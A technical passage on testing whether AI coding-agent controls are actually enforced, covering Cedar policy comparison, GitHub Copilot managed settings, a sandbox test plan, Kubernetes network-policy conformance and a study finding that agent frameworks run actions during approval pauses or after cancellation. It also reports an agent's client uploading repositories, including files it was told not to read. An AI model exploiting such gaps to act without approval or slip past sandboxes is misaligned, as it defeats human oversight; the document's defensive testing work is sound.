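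Clarkson and Schneider call a policy about whole sets of runs a hyperproperty. It is a collection **H** of acceptable sets, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of runs, *T*, is in **H**. Even if *T* is in **H**, a subset *T′* ⊆ *T* may not be.

For example, suppose an agent may download packages from either of two servers, and its choice must reveal nothing about the project. An administrator adds a rule that projects containing customer data may use only the first server. The agent can now do less than before, but if it contacts the second server, that server's operator learns that the project contains no customer data.

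Some confidentiality policies still hold when a translation removes some of the system's possible runs. One such policy requires any two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to anyone who can't see the secrets. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this. Two runs are also enough to show a violation, so an engineer can check the policy by modelling two copies of the system side by side and verifying an ordinary safety property of the pair.

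Researchers have also looked for translation methods that preserve a wider range of these policies. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed one called pop-refinement, and *Mapping Synthesis for Hyperproperties* describes an automated way to map a system's design onto a platform while preserving its information-flow properties.

### Which agent rules fit these methods today

| Part of the specification | Example | How well it fits |
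|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their parameters | No refunds above $1,000 | Well, if the rules are in Cedar |
| System calls with numeric arguments | No new namespaces through clone | Well in principle, because the filters are small and have no loops |
| Files and directories | Write only in /project/out | Partly, because the model must also cover links, mounts and ".." |
| The order of events | Run the tests before committing | Partly, because the model must include the session's history |
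| Information flow | The project's files must not influence requests to the registry | Poorly, because the check has to compare several runs |
| Rules in ordinary language | Be careful with sensitive data | Not until someone writes a formal version |

A team whose agent calls tools through a gateway with Cedar policies can use the existing analysis tools. For AppArmor profiles or Landlock rules, someone would first have to write formulas that accurately describe those mechanisms. Writing them is probably easier for Landlock, whose file rules only add permissions to directories, than for AppArmor's mount rules, whose meaning depends on many combinations of flags.

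Comparing two versions of a policy is probably the easiest way to start, because it doesn't require a separate formal specification. Suppose a language model revises a Cedar policy to fix a rule that was blocking legitimate work. The comparison can show whether the new version permits any request that the old one blocked, and a person then only has to review the change in permissions. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

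## Testing the controls that are actually running

A proof or a solver can compare one rule with another, but can't show that a particular machine has loaded the rule. A status display can't show this either. In OpenShell's issue 803, the status command showed a policy that Landlock wasn't enforcing.

Status displays in other products have similar limits. Claude Code's `/status` command names the source of its settings, and Anthropic suggests checking this line on one machine before sending a company's settings file to the rest. The line confirms that Claude Code found the settings file, but it can't show whether the operating system will stop a script from opening a forbidden file. Someone has to test that by running such a script where the agent works. The test can reveal a fault in any step between the written rule and the kernel.

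### Checking the file before deployment

Checking the file first still makes sense because it is quick and catches simple mistakes. GitHub lets companies control its coding agent, Copilot, through a file called `managed-settings.json`. GitHub (2026) describes the file as one set of rules for several clients, including a command-line tool, the code editor VS Code and a desktop app. On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for it. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's reason, which is that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

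A validator can detect a missing bracket or an unsupported setting, but a file that passes may still fail to restrict an agent. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* and *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* describe the first four cases below, and its announcement about settings for teams (GitHub, 2026) describes the last.

| What the validator can't know | What may happen |
|---|---|
| Whether a machine received the file | If a company distributes the file itself, a machine without it has no restrictions |
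| Whether the machine can run the sandbox | If GitHub's server supplies the settings, the command-line tool may run without a sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is also on |
| The operating system | On macOS and Linux, programs in the sandbox can't bypass Copilot's network proxy. On Windows, they have to cooperate |
| The kind of session | In VS Code, the detailed permission rules apply only to sessions that use a component called Agent Host |
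| The user's teams | If a user is in several teams, GitHub combines the team settings by taking the least restrictive value of each |

A valid file can also be too strict. Suppose an administrator lists /project as a directory that agents may write to, and a user's own settings list /project/out. Copilot drops the user's entry because it compares the two paths as text and doesn't check whether one contains the other. The administrator's list limits what users may grant but doesn't itself grant access, so the agent can't write to /project/out unless another setting allows it.

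GitHub has made some of these settings fail closed. If a company's settings include the `sandbox` section, clients too old to support it can't connect. The reviewers of the Landlock proposal wanted a similar check for old container runtimes.

Administrators can't always tell from documentation what a setting does. In July 2026, GitHub's documentation gave conflicting descriptions of the setting that stops users from turning off approval prompts. The *Enterprise managed settings reference* stated that the options `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths` still worked, while the configuration guide listed both as blocked. The current reference matches the guide. An administrator could have settled the question in July by starting Copilot with one of the options and checking whether it still asked for approval.

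The guide's section on verification doesn't suggest this. It says that users see new settings within about an hour, and that an administrator should check the licence of any user who doesn't. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* gives better advice, which is to verify the controls in the clients and environments that developers use.

### A test plan for the example specification

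The specification from the first section, with its author's two later decisions, has five clauses to test: reading, writing, permission bits, contact with the registry, and name lookups.

An agent can act through its file tool, a shell command, a child process (such as a script that the command starts) or a network client (such as its web tool). Each route needs its own test because different controls may apply to it. In *AI Agent Governance*, Roy and Narang describe how a researcher called Cereblab examined the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent, and found that its command-line program was uploading whole repositories in the background, including files that the agent had instructions not to read. The upload would have happened even if the model had followed those instructions perfectly.

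For each clause, the tester chooses one permitted and one forbidden action and tries both through every suitable route:

| Clause | Permitted action | Forbidden action | Routes | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read /project/test.txt | Read /project-old/test.txt | File tool, shell, child process | The output, for a random word in each file |
| Writing | Change /project/out/test.txt | Change /project/outside/test.txt | File tool, shell, child process | The files, from outside the sandbox |
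| Permission bits | Change them on /project/out/test.txt | Change them on /project/outside/test.txt | Shell, child process | The files' permissions, from outside the sandbox |
| Contact | Download a small package from the registry | Request a page from the tester's own server | Network client, shell, child process | The downloaded package and the server's log |
| Name lookup | Look up the registry's name | Look up a name in the tester's own domain | Shell, child process | The answer and the name server's log |

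This makes 26 attempts. The forbidden files are just outside the permitted directories because mistakes are more likely there. For example, trying to write to /etc wouldn't reveal a missing final slash in the rule for /project/out. For the same reason, the tester's server could have a host name that begins with the registry's name.

The tester should first run all 26 attempts with the controls turned off, and all of them should succeed, including the forbidden ones. If one fails, the cause may be an ordinary file permission or a server that is down, and a later failure with the controls on would not show that the controls blocked it. The user account that the agent runs under should therefore own all the test files, as in one of OpenShell's tests.

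A script should send the tool calls directly. Convective suggests having the agent try to read a denied folder. This is easier, but a model may decline to try, and its refusal could be mistaken for a working control.

With the controls on, each clause and route gives a pair of results:

| Permitted action | Forbidden action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The control works for these two actions |
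| Succeeds | Succeeds | Too permissive: the rule is missing, too broad or doesn't cover this route |
| Fails | Fails | Too strict, or something else is broken, such as the program's access to its own libraries |
| Fails | Succeeds | Too strict and too permissive: the rule may name the wrong path or reverse a condition |

Comparing the routes helps locate the fault. If the file tool can read the forbidden file but a shell command can't, the sandbox may cover only the shell, as it does in Claude Code. If a shell command can't read the file but a child process can, the control probably checks command text. If the agent can't change the contents of /project/outside/test.txt but can change its permission bits, the mechanism may be Landlock, which can't restrict that operation. Mounting the directory read-only would fix this.

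Some failures are acceptable. In OpenShell, the name lookup that the specification permits would probably fail, because the proxy normally looks up addresses for the agent. That is stricter than the specification, but the agent loses nothing it needs if the package still downloads.

### One network policy, many plugins

The same tests can compare several products that implement the same specification. In Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy specifies which pods may connect to which. Kubernetes stores the policy but leaves enforcement to a network plugin. Some plugins, such as Flannel, don't enforce policies, though Sovereign Cloud Stack's *KaaS Networking Standard* notes that administrators can combine Flannel with Calico, which does enforce them. A cluster with Flannel alone still accepts and displays policies. *Testing Kubernetes Network Policy Enforcement with Sonobuoy* (Brand, 2019) describes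 running Kubernetes' own tests on two clusters. Several tests failed on one cluster, and all passed on the other, which used Calico.

Those early tests had poor documentation, and according to Kubernetes' *KEP-1611*, this made it hard for plugin developers to compare their products. Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes the tests that replaced them:

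1. The test creates nine pods, three in each of the namespaces x, y and z. Each runs a small server.
2. It tries to connect from every pod to every pod, including itself, which gives 81 results. With no policies, every connection should succeed.
3. It adds, changes or deletes a policy, or changes the labels that policies use to select pods.
4. It tries all 81 connections again and compares the results with the expected ones.

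These tests exposed a fault in the OVN Kubernetes plugin. The tested policy should have permitted all 81 connections, but the 27 from namespace x failed. Certain policies had changed the plugin's internal state, and it kept blocking traffic even after the test had deleted every policy. Comparing the current policy with its translation might not have revealed the fault, because a deleted policy could be the cause.

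The new tests cover about 30 common scenarios. To cover more, Matt Fenwick wrote Cyclonus, which generates policies that vary in direction, port, protocol and pod selection. Cyclonus uses its own implementation of the NetworkPolicy specification to work out which connections each policy should permit, then tests the policy on a real cluster. Cedar's developers use the same idea when they compare their Rust code with a formal model.

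In one of the 112 cases in a sample Cyclonus run, a rule lets a pod connect to certain other pods on port 81 but doesn't name a protocol. Kubernetes treats a missing protocol as TCP, so the case passes only if TCP connections to port 81 succeed and UDP traffic to the same port fails. A plugin that treated the missing field as "any protocol" would wrongly allow the UDP traffic and fail the case.

Cyclonus found problems in almost every plugin its developers tried. By April 2021, Antrea and Calico handled all its scenarios after small fixes. Cilium handled most of them, apart from features it was known not to support fully, such as some rules based on pod IP addresses. Kubernetes gave no percentages, and all three plugins have changed since. Cyclonus's documentation mentions daily tests of Antrea and Cilium.

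A plugin could pass every generated conformance test and still mishandle traffic to some types of Kubernetes "service". A service gives a group of pods a stable address, and some types accept connections from outside the cluster. *feat(Policy Assistant): support LoadBalancer and NodePort services in "generate" conformance tests* (huntergregory, February 2025) pointed out that the generated tests covered only the type meant for use inside a cluster, and proposed 18 more cases.

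### Approvals, cancellations and time limits

A status display can be accurate and still mislead. If an agent asks for approval and its software shows the run as "paused", most people would assume that the agent is doing nothing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested this assumption on six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

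Each test is a tiny workflow that uses no language model, so only the framework's behaviour varies. The workflow adds a line to a log in place of a real action, such as sending an email or making a payment. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, then checked when each line appeared and how many times.

| Control | What a user would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No sensitive action before the decision | An action ran during the pause in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
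| Resuming after approval | Each action happens once | Earlier actions ran again in both versions of LangGraph, but not in the LlamaIndex, Microsoft or OpenAI frameworks |
| Cancellation | No action after the run stops | A tool in a separate thread finished its work anyway in all five Python frameworks |
| Time limit | No action after the deadline | Actions ran late in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

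CrewAI doesn't appear in the first result because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run.

The approval problem occurs when two branches of a workflow run in the same step. One pauses for approval while the other performs its action, so a person who rejects the request is too late to stop that action. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that LangGraph scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions on other branches in later steps did so, nor did any of the 363 that came after the request on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing the sensitive action after the approval on the same branch.

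Whether this is a fault depends on what the approval was for. If a person is deciding whether to approve a payment and the other branch is saving an unrelated report, there is little reason to hold up the report. But LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests everything stops. Khan calls the result a mismatch between what users expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

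Khan then let four language models choose the actions, with 300 runs each in LangGraph. A sensitive action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. This happened every time a model requested the sensitive action together with a harmless one, which is unsurprising because the test always put the sensitive action on a branch beside the approval.

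The 215 runs show that the problem can occur with real models, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because Khan chose the three tasks most likely to cause it. In customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the models made 71 sets of requests that included a sensitive action, and none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did sometimes request two changes at once. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that ran while a person was deciding.

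#### Repairs

Some frameworks already avoid some of these problems. Three of them save completed work, so they don't repeat it after an approval. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

Khan's own repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. It follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
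- It keeps refusing an action that someone has rejected.
- It releases each action only once.
- After someone cancels a run, it refuses all further actions from that run.

When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none ran during the pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change.

Like OPA, SoundGate checks only the actions submitted to it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect bypasses it. Khan therefore also tested ways to make the kernel block every network connection except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to contact another server, so the developer finds out. Actions that change only local files need a separate restriction, such as seccomp or Landlock.

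### What a passing test leaves open

A test covers only the actions it includes. Libseccomp's faulty filter would probably have passed a test that used only one or two of Horn's addresses. The 26 attempts in the plan above could miss a mistake just as easily. For example, none of them connects to the registry on a forbidden port. Testers can add a case for each fault they discover.

A test also needs to check something that would change if the control failed. The AppArmor label that one OpenShell user checked would have been the same whether or not Landlock worked. Khan avoided this kind of error by running a script before testing Landlock. The script applied a rule that permitted no writes and confirmed that a write failed, which showed that the kernel was enforcing Landlock.

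A test can also mislead if it runs too soon. In the sample run, Cyclonus waits 15 seconds after each change so that the plugin has time to apply it. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot refreshes its settings hourly, so a test run soon after a change may check the old rules. A cancelled tool may perform its action some time after the framework reports that the run has stopped, so a cancellation test that reads the log immediately would miss it.

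Test results go out of date when the kernel, the container runtime or the agent changes. Khan gives the exact version of each framework for this reason, and Convective recommends keeping the tests in a script and running them after every change. But some changes happen on a company's servers, where the user can't see them. According to Roy and Narang, on 13 July 2026 a change on the server stopped Grok Build from uploading whole repositories. Testing the same program on the same machine could have given different results the day before and the day after, so the script should also run on a schedule.
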